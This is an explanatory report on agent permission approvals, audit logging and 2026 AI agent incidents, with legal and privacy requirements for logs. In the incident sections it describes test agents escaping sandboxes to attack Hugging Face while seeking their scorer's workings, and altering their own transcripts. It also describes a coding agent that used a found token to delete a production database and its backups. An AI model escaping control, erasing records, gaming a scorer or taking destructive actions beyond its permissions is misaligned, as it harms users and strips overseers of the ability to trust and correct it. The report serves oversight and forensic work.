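The largest test comes from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). A research vendor gave 1,053 paid testers a coding task in a test environment. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which would never run. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

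Anthropic published these figures to explain why it was making its automated check the default, so it had an interest in the result. The testers also weren't working on their own projects and had little to lose, and an engineer responsible for a live customer database may be more careful. The low stakes don't explain the drop during a session as easily, because they were the same at the start. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

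In ordinary use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, but the same users reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval. The high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness, since most prompts concern routine commands. But a plan gives users enough to form an opinion about, which is an argument for asking the manager about a whole release instead of every command in it.

In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the generated code, 61% often approved at least one type of agent action without a close look. Developers who knew of security or privacy problems did this more often than others, so awareness alone doesn't seem to prevent it. The sample wasn't representative, and the developers reported their own habits.

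A long run of approvals is poor evidence that a person trusts an agent. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, suggests that repeated approval may come from habit, fatigue or the need to keep work moving. Product design contributes to this. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) covers 15 systems that ask for approval while the agent works, most of which ask about single commands or calls. Some also offer an "always allow" choice, which replaces all later decisions with one.

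*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports about agents and file systems and finds that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. The user had switched on automatic approval in 80 of these, and the prompt had given the user too little information in 31. For example, a prompt to run a setup script doesn't show what the script will do.

Better prompts help somewhat. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) examines requests that look harmless until the reviewer considers what the agent did earlier. In its main example, a user allows an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. The agent copies raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv, then asks to send that file to the auditor. The request looks harmless because the recipient is correct and the file name is unremarkable.

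Hossain and colleagues divided 80 volunteers into four groups, each with a different approval screen, and collected 960 decisions:

| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The details, the user's original instruction and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
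| The same facts, arranged to show the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

The fourth screen would show that the attachment contains raw invoice rows and that the agent is about to send it to the auditor. The difference between the last two screens could be due to chance, because the 95% interval for the adjusted difference runs from 19.7 points fewer unsafe approvals to 3.8 points more. Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. People approved about a quarter of the unsafe requests even with the best screen.

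Careful review also takes time. At 38.6 seconds each, 100 approvals a day would take the manager more than an hour, so the company has to request approval rarely if it wants careful decisions. One approval per release is manageable. The approval service can also merge duplicate requests and limit how many can wait at once. Kodathala and colleagues list such limits as a property of a sound approval system, but none of the seven runtimes in which they could measure this limits a flood of requests within a run.

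Protecting approvals is useful even if reviewers miss a lot, because the executor's checks work however tired the manager is. They stop the agent from running an unapproved version, running the approved version twice or inventing an approval. After a bad release, the company can also check the record to see whether the manager approved that version, then decide whether to change its software or the way it asks people to review releases.

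The approval service can also keep some evidence of how carefully the manager reviewed a request by storing what the page displayed, when the manager opened it and when they approved. If the manager approved a release of 40 files two seconds after opening the page, a reviewer has good reason to ask the manager about it. A ten-minute gap proves less, because the manager may have left the page open while doing something else.

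## What investigations of agent incidents show about their logs

Several incidents from 2026 are documented well enough to show which records investigators had, who controlled those records, and which questions the investigators couldn't answer. The largest is the July attack on Hugging Face, a platform where companies and researchers share AI models and datasets.

### Three reconstructions of one attack

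OpenAI was using an evaluation called ExploitGym to test how well its models could find and exploit software weaknesses. It ran the agents in sandboxes, closed environments intended to keep them off the internet and apart from one another. Some agents got out, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into part of Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face and OpenAI each investigated, and so did three researchers from METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit.

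#### Hugging Face

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, describes a swarm of "tens of thousands of automated actions" and mentions a log of more than 17,000 recorded events, which it calls the full log of the attacker's actions. The company's later technical timeline is more cautious. Its summary, quoted in Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), gives about 17,600 actions that Hugging Face was "able to recover". The agents had used another company's sandbox as a base outside OpenAI's network. While stopping the intrusion, Hugging Face retrieved only some of the agents' logs from that sandbox, which it matched with its own platform logs, so 17,600 is a minimum.

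Hugging Face was also lucky to have those logs. According to the timeline, the agents could run commands as administrators on the outside sandbox, so the logs, which were the main source for the reconstruction, were within the agents' permissions until Hugging Face copied them.

Even partial logs supported detailed findings. Hugging Face could date the recovered actions to between 02:28 UTC on 9 July and 14:14 UTC on 13 July and tell failed attempts from successful ones. Most of the actions failed, according to Fortune (2026). Adrien Carreira, who helped write the timeline, noticed that every destructive request to the cloud platform carried a setting that makes the platform simulate the action without performing it. If the log had recorded only the names of the requests, they would have looked like attempts to destroy data.

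Hugging Face couldn't tell from its own records whose agents these were, and on 16 July it still didn't know which model was involved. OpenAI identified them after a monitoring tool alerted it on 19 July to unusual identity-related requests. The next day, according to OpenAI's technical report, its staff found Hugging Face credentials among files they had preserved from an account on another company's storage platform. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials. In its own investigation, it had also found the same storage account and the name of an OpenAI server. The match was convincing because each company had found the same details in records that the other didn't control.

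#### OpenAI

OpenAI had its agents' transcripts, its security alerts and preserved storage, so it could trace events from the first unauthorised messages in May to the last intrusion in July. It identified two models and attributed most of the activity to one that it used only for internal research. Hugging Face had no logs of the escape from the sandbox, so its timeline relies on OpenAI's account for that part.

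OpenAI reports several of its findings as "no evidence". For example, it confirmed that agents had replaced a trusted software image in an internal store. Other tests could have run the replacement, but OpenAI found no evidence that any had. The value of that finding depends on whether OpenAI logged every use of the store.

In its first disclosure, Hugging Face said it had found no evidence of tampering with public models and datasets, and that its published software packages were "verified clean". The second statement is stronger because a company can check a package against a known good copy even if the log is incomplete.

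#### METR and Redwood Research

For *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) had detailed records of the agents' reasoning but depended on OpenAI to supply them. They had about 1,300 transcripts, plus more than 70,000 messages and files from the agents' improvised message board. They estimated that about 1,200 agents used the board and about 700 joined the attack.

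OpenAI limited the investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July and could remove non-public information from the published text. The researchers say that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. They took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models for the analysis. They didn't see OpenAI's own report before publication or check its claims.

The completeness of the evidence also depended on OpenAI. The researchers worked at its offices for six days over three visits, and OpenAI provided a fuller set of transcripts for the last visit after they pointed out gaps. A small fraction of the relevant activity is still missing. The researchers had to reconstruct the times of messages, and they don't know why many agents stopped early on 12 July. Attribution was difficult even with the agents' own words. The researchers first thought "PHASEONE" in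 the messages meant a project stage and learned only on their third visit that it was an agent's name.

In The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*, Wijk calls the AI-assisted reading of the transcripts "very credulous" because the agents' reasoning often swayed the models that read it.

The transcripts are also not fully reliable evidence. Wijk and colleagues found that agents tried to alter or delete parts of their own transcripts, and that about 7% of the transcripts the researchers evaluated contained successful alterations, all of them small. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a summary published the same day, doesn't mention this. Nobody can tell from the transcripts alone whether other alterations went unnoticed. For the actions that reached Hugging Face, its platform logs offer a separate check.

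#### Where the accounts differ

| | Hugging Face | OpenAI | METR and Redwood Research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main records | Some of the agents' logs from an outside sandbox, and its own platform logs | Transcripts, security alerts and preserved storage | About 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files |
| Who controlled them | The agents had administrator rights on the sandbox; Hugging Face ran the platform | OpenAI | OpenAI |
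| What they established | About 17,600 actions and the data they reached | The route from the test to Hugging Face, and the models involved | How many agents took part, and how they coordinated |
| What stayed unknown | Whose agents they were, until OpenAI made contact; actions missing from the recovered logs | Events that its systems may not have logged | Activity outside the dates or missing from the data; why many agents stopped on 12 July |

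The investigators agree on most of the events but differ somewhat on the motive. Hugging Face inferred that the agents wanted to steal the solutions to their test. Wijk and colleagues, who could read the agents' reasoning, concluded that the attack seemed mainly meant to find out how the test's automatic scorer worked. OpenAI says the search for solutions was a primary motive. It adds that most agents already had the correct answer but believed the scorer would also check how they had found it.

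Platform logs can't settle this disagreement because they don't record the agents' reasons, and the reasons in the transcripts come from hundreds of agents that influenced one another.

### Warnings before the attack

OpenAI had evidence weeks before the agents reached Hugging Face. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using a message board and noticed that agents had reached the internet without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring tool flagged suspicious network activity. Responders traced it to ExploitGym and found that agents were using Artifactory, an internal service for distributing software packages, as a message board. The on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop.

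A second alert followed on 5 July, after heavy use by the agents made Artifactory unavailable. This time the responders found that agents had gained administrator rights over it. They fixed the weaknesses they knew about, and the tests resumed on 7 July. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for the response didn't know about the message board or understand the significance of the agents' communication. An archive outside the agents' permissions would have preserved these warnings, but somebody would still have had to pass them to a person with the authority to stop the tests.

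OpenAI also had monitors that read models' reasoning and flag dangerous behaviour, but it hadn't run them on these tests. It estimates that its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face. That estimate may be optimistic because OpenAI made it after the attack, when it knew what to look for.

The repair in early July also put evidence at risk. OpenAI rebuilt Artifactory, which cleared the message board, but it had preserved the old storage first. A company that replaces a faulty agent's machine can lose evidence the same way. Unless the agent's transcript is already archived, someone has to copy the old disk before engineers wipe it.

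### Traces on other organisations' systems

Outside researchers have found activity that OpenAI had not disclosed, partly in records that other organisations happened to keep. According to Mint's *OpenAI rogue agents targeted govt and varsity websites in US, Australia*, the AI oversight lab Transluce examined thousands of publicly visible requests to a web security service and found signs of agent activity as early as 6 March. The service had no part in OpenAI's tests, but its stored requests served much like a copy of the log held by an independent party.

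Such records show only the activity that passed through the service. Transluce found no evidence that attempts in late May against a university library and an education data site had succeeded, but the sites' own logs would better show what their servers sent back.

Estimates of the extent of this activity have kept growing. The Express Tribune (2026), citing Reuters, reported that six independent investigations had together found more than 10 undisclosed websites where OpenAI's agents had exchanged messages. Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI identified 18 and thought it "almost certain" that more remained unknown. Researchers quoted in Fortune (2026) later found signs of activity both before and after the period their first report covered.

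#### Asymmetric Security's investigation

On 1 October 2026, the digital forensics company Asymmetric Security published evidence, gathered in a 48-hour investigation, that OpenAI's agents had probed another 55 websites between March and September, according to The Indian Express's *How OpenAI’s runaway agents covered their tracks while targeting govt websites* (2026). The sites included those of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and the Mayo Clinic, a hospital group.

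The investigators couldn't fully establish what data the agents had taken because some records on outside services were gone or private. They also couldn't tell whether the agents had meant to hide anything or were only working around the limits of a test exercise, according to Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI agents hid hacking traces on government sites*, which relays a Financial Times report. Pippa Thompson, a co-founder of Asymmetric, called deliberate concealment possible. OpenAI replied that most of the activity involved routine research tasks.

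Information Age's *OpenAI researchers fired after sharing ‘sensitive’ safety data* reports that some data was unavailable because the accounts holding it had expired after 48 hours. An expiry rule leaves the same gap whether an agent chose the service to hide its work or for convenience.

OpenAI is better placed to investigate intent. Zainab Ali Majid, another co-founder, points out in Antena 3's *Au acționat ca niște hackeri umani* that OpenAI is the main party with access to its agents' reasoning logs, while the affected organisations hold some records. An outside investigator can therefore document a gap in the records but needs the operator's cooperation to look for the reason.

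#### Late notice and short retention

An Australian case shows how an operator's delay in notifying a victim can use up the period for which the victim retains its logs. Mint reports that an OpenAI agent accessed public and non-public files on a Medicare statistics portal on 18 June, and that OpenAI notified Services Australia, the responsible agency, 84 days later, on 10 September. According to Antena 3, the prime minister said the email went to a public address and took five more days to reach the country's cybersecurity department.

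By then 89 days had passed, so an organisation that relied only on the 90-day default history on AWS or Azure would have had about one day left to copy the entries. Australian officials haven't said this happened to them. But OpenAI has notified more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity, according to Information Age, and some may keep logs for only a few weeks. The search that led to those notices covers about 50 petabytes of data and costs more than US$500,000 a day.

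### One credential for a database and its backups

In April 2026, a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, which makes reservation and payment software for rental businesses, mostly car rental companies. PocketOS was using the agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, for a routine task in a test environment. Logs were not at issue, but the case shows the danger of letting one credential control both the original data and its backups.

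According to the AI Incident Database (2026), the agent decided to fix a credential mismatch by deleting a storage volume at Railway, which hosted PocketOS's data. It searched the code, found an access token in an unrelated file and used it for the deletion. A single request removed the production database and all the backups attached to the volume. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) records a 30-hour outage and significant data loss.

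Much of the public account comes from the company's founder, Crane, who writes in the subtitle of *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that the agent "Confessed in Writing". The confession doesn't prove why the agent acted, and the deletion request and the missing volume are better evidence of what it did.

If PocketOS had kept an audit log on the same volume, the agent's request would have deleted it too. Particle.news' *Claude-Powered Agent Wipes PocketOS Production Database and Backups* reports that PocketOS first had to fall back on a three-month-old backup, and that Railway later restored the lost data from its off-site disaster backups, which the request had not affected.

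### Successful erasure and selection bias

Before the July attack, the evidence suggested that agents rarely interfered with their records. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases, collected for its risk report of February to March 2026, in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions. In 5 cases, the agent took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer review. No agent took effective steps to disable monitoring or erase evidence from its transcripts or other logs. METR concluded that routine monitoring could have caught all 44 cases if someone had applied it.

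The cases came from three sources:

- 18 from METR's own evaluations of AI models
- 24 from public documents, including 21 from Anthropic's system cards, the reports it publishes about its models
- 2 that companies shared anonymously

Each of these incidents is known because somebody noticed it. If an agent had erased all the evidence of a violation, METR would have had nothing to collect. This is selection bias, because the way cases are collected makes them differ from the full set of events. METR writes that it can't rule out much more severe incidents that companies didn't report or didn't catch.

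To illustrate how large the effect could be, suppose agents commit 460 violations and erase the evidence of 20. Reviewers discover one in ten of the other 440, but only one in a hundred of those whose evidence was erased.

| | Violations | Chance of discovery | Expected number in the collection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence left in place | 440 | 10% | 44 |
| Evidence erased | 20 | 1% | 0.2 |

There is then about an 82% chance (0.99²⁰) that the collection contains no case of erasure, which would match METR's result, even though agents erased the evidence of more than 4% of their violations.

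The sample is also small. Even if METR had drawn its 44 incidents at random from all violations, finding no case of erasure would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 6.6%. At that rate, about 5% of random samples of 44 would contain no such case.

However, METR's selection probably favoured serious cases, because it found more than 100 cheating solutions in its own evaluations and included the ones it considered most interesting. It would therefore probably have listed any erasure it detected. The absence of such cases is reasonable evidence about the incidents people discovered in early 2026, but much weaker evidence about those they missed.

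A test with a known number of runs gives a better basis for a rate than a list of incidents alone. Jungco (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Took 19 Unauthorised Actions During UK Cyber Tests*, reports that the UK AI Security Institute tested agents based on two recent models and recorded 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 runs, or about 8% of the runs. The count includes only actions that the institute detected.

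A company can check for erased log entries by comparing the agent's log with an outside record of the same actions, as in the September deletion example. It can do this even if no one has noticed a violation.

### Ample evidence or early protection

Some security writers emphasise how much evidence agents already leave. VPNCentral's *Hackers Used Claude and Codex Agents in Real-World Exploitation* describes a case in which investigators recovered an attacker's local agent logs, and notes that session histories, prompts, tool-call logs and generated scripts can all help reconstruct an intrusion. The July attack also left a great deal of evidence. On this view, a company with little time should read its logs before building stronger protection for them.

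OpenAI's missed warnings support that argument, since the evidence existed but people failed to act on it. Reading logs also takes preparation. Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack logs with commercial AI models, but the providers' safety filters blocked the requests because the logs contained real attack commands. It then ran GLM-5.2, a model that anyone can download, on its own servers and finished the analysis in hours instead of the usual days. Hugging Face advises other companies to have such a model ready before an incident.

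The case for protecting logs early is that a company can't protect a log after an agent has changed it. The company can still improve its analysis after an incident and read the same records again, as METR and Redwood Research did when they received more transcripts. In Gans and Holden's model, the prospect of an audit deters an agent only if the evidence survives.

The July findings also make forecasts based on METR's earlier collection less reliable, because agents succeeded in altering some records only months later. They don't show that ordinary commercial agents often do the same, since the agents in the July attack ran with reduced safeguards and most of the activity came from a model that OpenAI had trained to be unusually persistent. OpenAI's tests suggest that its production set-up can reduce a model's tendency to compromise infrastructure in ExploitGym more than a hundredfold. A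 company that rents a commercial model is probably at greater risk from a careless deletion, as at PocketOS, than from deliberate tampering.

That is still a reason to move the log, and moving it need not take much time away from reading it. Sending a copy to an account where the agent has no role is mostly a one-time job, but someone has to keep reading the entries for as long as the agent works. There was plenty of evidence from July partly because Hugging Face and other organisations kept records that OpenAI's agents didn't control. The agents' own logs on the outside sandbox weren't protected in this way, and Hugging Face recovered only some of them.

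## What laws and standards require, and the limits that privacy sets

A law, a contract or a customer's security rules may require a company to keep an agent's logs. Many such rules require logging, fewer require protecting the logs against changes, and fewer still require storing them outside the system they record. Data-protection law can conflict with these requirements, because it may require the company to erase personal data that is under a retention lock.

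### NIST's catalogue of security controls

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes SP 800-53, a catalogue of security and privacy controls. US federal agencies must apply it to most of their systems, but it is voluntary for other organisations unless a contract requires it. An agency rates each system as low, moderate or high impact, depending on how much harm a failure could do. Each rating has a minimum set of controls, called a baseline.

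The control AU-9 is in all three baselines and requires an organisation to protect audit information and logging tools from unauthorised access, modification and deletion. According to STIGViewer, a site that reproduces NIST's text, audit information includes log settings as well as records, so AU-9 also covers changes to those settings. But it prohibits only unauthorised changes, and an administrator who gave the deployment agent full rights could argue that anything the agent did was authorised.

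NIST adds stricter versions of the control, called enhancements. Open Security Architecture, another site that reproduces the catalogue, lists five of them:

| Enhancement | What the organisation must do | Baselines that include it |
|---|---|---|
| AU-9(1) | Write logs to hardware-enforced write-once media | None |
| AU-9(2) | Store logs on a physically different system or component | High |
| AU-9(3) | Protect the logs' integrity with cryptography | High |
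| AU-9(4) | Let only a chosen subset of privileged users manage logging | Moderate, high |
| AU-9(5) | Require dual authorisation to move or delete chosen audit information | None |

AU-9(2) comes closest to requiring a log archive. STIGViewer's *Store on Separate Physical Systems or Components* explains that storing audit records separately is meant to keep someone who compromises the audited system from also compromising its records. But physical separation doesn't guarantee separate permissions, since the agent's role may cover both machines. Two AWS accounts have separate permissions but may share hardware, so a company that uses one as its archive may have to persuade an assessor that that account counts as a different component.

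The organisation also decides how often to store the logs there, and the agent could still alter entries between transfers.

AU-9(4) and AC-5 both deal with permissions. AC-5, which is in the moderate and high baselines, requires an organisation to identify which duties need separating and set access rights to match. In its commentary, NIST recommends that people who administer access control should not also administer audit functions. In the example, whoever assigns the agent's role should therefore not run the log archive. NIST wrote AC-5 with people in mind, so a company has to decide for itself whether to separate its agents' duties in the same way.

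Dual authorisation requires approval from two authorised individuals, according to Tenable's *Dual Authorization*, so a second agent's approval would not be enough. A company that adopts AU-9(5), the dual authorisation control, should also apply it to the archive's encryption key.

Another NIST control, AC-20, applies when an organisation sends logs to an outside firm. One of its enhancements allows staff to store the organisation's information on an external system only after checking that system's controls or signing an agreement with its operator.

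### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act requires logging for AI systems that it classes as high-risk. Article 12 requires such a system to "technically allow for the automatic recording of events" throughout its lifetime. Someone who fills in a log by hand doesn't meet that requirement. According to Help Net Security's *What the EU AI Act requires for AI agent logging*, the records have to serve three purposes:

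- identifying situations in which the system may present a risk or has changed substantially
- monitoring the system after it goes on the market
- letting the organisation that uses the system monitor its operation

The Act leaves the format and most of the contents of the logs to the company. It is more specific about remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database. Logs from those systems must identify the people who verified a match, which is the closest the logging articles come to requiring an approval record.

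Article 19 requires providers, the companies that develop a system or put their name on it, to keep the logs they control for at least six months. Article 26 requires the same of deployers, the organisations that use the system. The Act so leaves the logs with the organisations whose conduct a regulator may later want to examine.

None of the three articles explicitly requires logs to be tamper-proof or tamper-evident, or to be stored outside the agent's permissions. Still, a company that can't rule out alterations should expect a regulator to doubt its records. Help Net Security's contributor goes further, arguing that a company needs these safeguards because a log that someone could have altered unnoticed has no value as evidence. But entries that match an independent record are still useful. The contributor, who is developing a product that signs agents' logs, also claims that signing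 each action with a key the agent doesn't hold will meet Article 12's aim, but signing can't make an incomplete log complete.

Whether the Act applies to an agent depends on what the agent does. Annex III lists high-risk uses, including credit scoring, screening job applicants and deciding who receives public benefits. The list would probably cover an agent that ranks applicants, but probably not one that only releases ordinary business software.

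Lawmakers postponed these duties in July 2026. According to Zhao, they will now take effect on 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety law. Articles written before July, including Help Net Security's, give the old date of August 2026 for Annex III. Fines for a large company can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

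#### Standards still in draft

Two technical standards may fill in some of what Article 12 leaves open. The European standard prEN 18229-1 covers logging and was still awaiting approval on 29 September 2026. The international standard ISO/IEC 24970, on AI system logging, has been at stage 50.20, the start of the vote on the final draft, since 28 August. That vote normally takes eight weeks.

Once the EU publishes a reference to a European standard in its Official Journal, regulators presume that a company following the standard meets the duties it covers. Until then, a company has to justify its own choices. A company would be taking a risk if it assumed that either standard will require separate storage.

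### Guidance written for agents

NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE) has sought public comment on tamper-proof agent logs but has not yet set a rule. Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, asked how to ensure that agents "log their actions and intent in a tamper-proof and verifiable manner" and how to link an agent's actions to a person's authorisation. Comments closed on 2 April. The paper proposes a project to produce a practice guide with worked examples, which might include agents that develop and deploy software.

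According to NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, the centre has released a summary of the comments and is still accepting feedback. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a post based partly on those comments, recommends giving agents their own identifiers and credentials but doesn't prescribe where to keep the logs.

The IETF draft known as AIMS goes further. It began as a personal proposal. According to IDPro's *Assembly Required*, the proposal reflected the view that the industry already had the standards it needed and only had to combine them. An IETF working group published its own version in September 2026. Zhao quotes the draft's rule that audit records "MUST be tamper-evident". Software that claims to follow the draft has to meet that condition, but the draft creates no legal duty.

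AIMS also requires software to back a confirmation in the agent's interface with a grant from the authorization server. One of the emails in Zhao's example had no such grant. But Zhao notes that the draft's seven minimum audit fields include the requested action but not its details. A log could meet that minimum by recording that an agent sent an email, without recording the recipient.

An earlier-stage individual draft submitted to the IETF proposes that an independent party hold the evidence, so that a regulator or court can verify it without the operator's cooperation. The draft also calls for evidence complete enough to reveal omissions. Zhao's proof shows that revealing omissions requires a record of the agent's actions from someone other than the audited party.

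The 2026 consensus report from Singapore, which had more than 100 contributors, has no legal force. It advises developers to record an agent's inputs, tool calls, outputs and reasoning, and advises deployers to make the logs tamper-evident and protect them. It also describes regulators and standards bodies as converging on logs that are automatic, tamper-evident and comprehensive. For the EU, that description goes beyond the wording of Article 12.

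| Text | Legal force | Logging | Protection from change | Storage outside the logged system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Binding for high-risk systems from the postponed dates | Yes | Not explicitly | No |
| SP 800-53 | Binding for most US federal systems | Yes | Yes, in every baseline | In the high baseline |
| NCCoE concept paper | None; a request for comments | A question | A question | No |
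| AIMS draft | None | Yes | Changes must be detectable | Tamper-evidence alone doesn't require it |
| Singapore report | None; recommendations | Yes | Yes | Not specifically |

The company with the deployment agent may therefore have no legal duty to move its logs. Its reasons for moving them are mainly practical, unless a customer's contract requires the move.

### Erasing data from a log that nobody can change

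An agent's log can easily contain personal data, for example when a user names a customer in a prompt or the agent emails a patient. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets organisations keep personal data only as long as they need it for a stated purpose. Under Article 17, people can ask an organisation to erase their data, for instance when it no longer needs the data. The organisation normally has one month to respond and can take two more for complex requests.

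The right has exceptions. An organisation may keep data that it needs to meet a legal obligation or to bring or defend a legal claim. A company may also still need a log for security. The conflict arises when those reasons run out before the retention lock does, as they might here:

```
1 January        a log file with a customer's name enters the archive,
                 under a 365-day compliance lock
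1 March          the customer asks the company to erase the name
1 April          the company's normal deadline to respond
1 July           the AI Act's six-month minimum ends, if it applies
next 1 January   the lock expires
```

If the agent is high-risk, the company can cite the six-month minimum as its reason for keeping the data until July, although Articles 19 and 26 allow other laws, in particular EU data-protection law, to set a different period. From July the company needs another reason, such as a dispute with the customer. Without one, it must erase data that the platform prevents it from deleting. The deployment agent is probably not high-risk, so its owner would need a reason other than the six-month minimum from the start.

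The company can avoid much of the problem by keeping names out of the locked log. An entry for a deleted file needs the file's identifier but usually not the name of the customer who uploaded it. Engineers propose four ways to handle personal data that does have to go in.

#### Storing hashes instead of the data

The company could store a hash of the customer's number in the locked log and keep the number itself in a database that allows deletion. But if the hash is a plain one, someone could hash every possible number and look for a match. An eight-digit number has 100 million possible values, so a program that tries 10 million a second would find the match in at most ten seconds. Deleting the number from the database would therefore not anonymise the log.

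Adding a long random secret to the number before hashing prevents this:

```
locked log        14:02:11  agent emailed invoice 8812 to customer 7c0e...
deletable table   7c0e...   customer 40172265, secret 91f4...
```

To erase the customer, the company deletes the row and every copy of the secret. Nobody can then test whether 7c0e... belonged to a particular number. The log hasn't changed, so its hash chain and any witness's copy of the fingerprint still match. But the invoice number may still identify the customer through the billing system, so the company has to check what else in the entry could identify them.

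#### Destroying encryption keys

Hashing suits short identifiers. For longer material, such as a prompt, the company can encrypt the personal parts before they enter the archive, with a different key for each customer. Reviewers can read the text while the key exists. Once the company destroys the key and all its backups, the encrypted text stays locked in the archive, but nobody can read it. This also works on copies at a second cloud provider, which the company would otherwise have to find and delete one by one.

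Encrypting each customer's details under a separate key is harder in free text. A transcript may mention 40 customers, and software would have to find every name and encrypt each under the right key. If the whole transcript had one key, deleting it to meet one customer's erasure request would also leave the reviewer unable to read the details about the other 39.

The GDPR does not state that destroying an encryption key counts as erasing the data. Those who argue that it does say that data falls outside the regulation if nobody has a means reasonably likely to be used to identify the person. Whether that condition is met depends on how strong the encryption is and whether a copy of the key survives, so a company should get legal advice before relying on this argument.

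Both methods let someone make log entries unreadable, which the lock was meant to prevent. An agent that could delete the keys could hide whom its actions had affected, and an insider could present a cover-up as an erasure request. The keys and the table of secrets must therefore also be outside the agent's permissions. Two people should approve each erasure, and the archive should keep an entry with the date, the reason and the affected records, but not the name of the person whose data was erased.

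#### Short retention and restricted reading

A shorter lock reduces the conflict without any special software. A 30-day lock would expire in time to meet the deadline for most erasure requests. But if a notice came as late as OpenAI's to Services Australia, a victim with 30 days of logs would have no entries left from the day of the access. A company can compromise by keeping full transcripts for a few months and a sparse record, without customers' names, for longer. AIMS also provides for limits on access and retention, according to Zhao.

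Restricting who may read the archive can't satisfy a valid erasure request, because the data still exists. It does reduce the harm from data that the company has good reason to keep. In some situations, the GDPR also gives people a right to have their data stored but not otherwise used. A customer who wants to sue over an agent's mistake may prefer this to erasure, which would destroy the customer's own evidence.

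It makes sense for most companies to first leave personal data out of the logs where possible, then encrypt what remains, and then lock the logs against changes and deletion for no longer than they can justify. In every case, access to read the logs should be restricted.

Approval records are harder to strip of personal data because they are meant to show who gave approval. If a manager who approved a release leaves the company and asks for erasure, the company can reasonably keep the manager's name while a dispute over that release is still possible. It would have a weaker case for keeping a record of how long the manager spent on the approval page.
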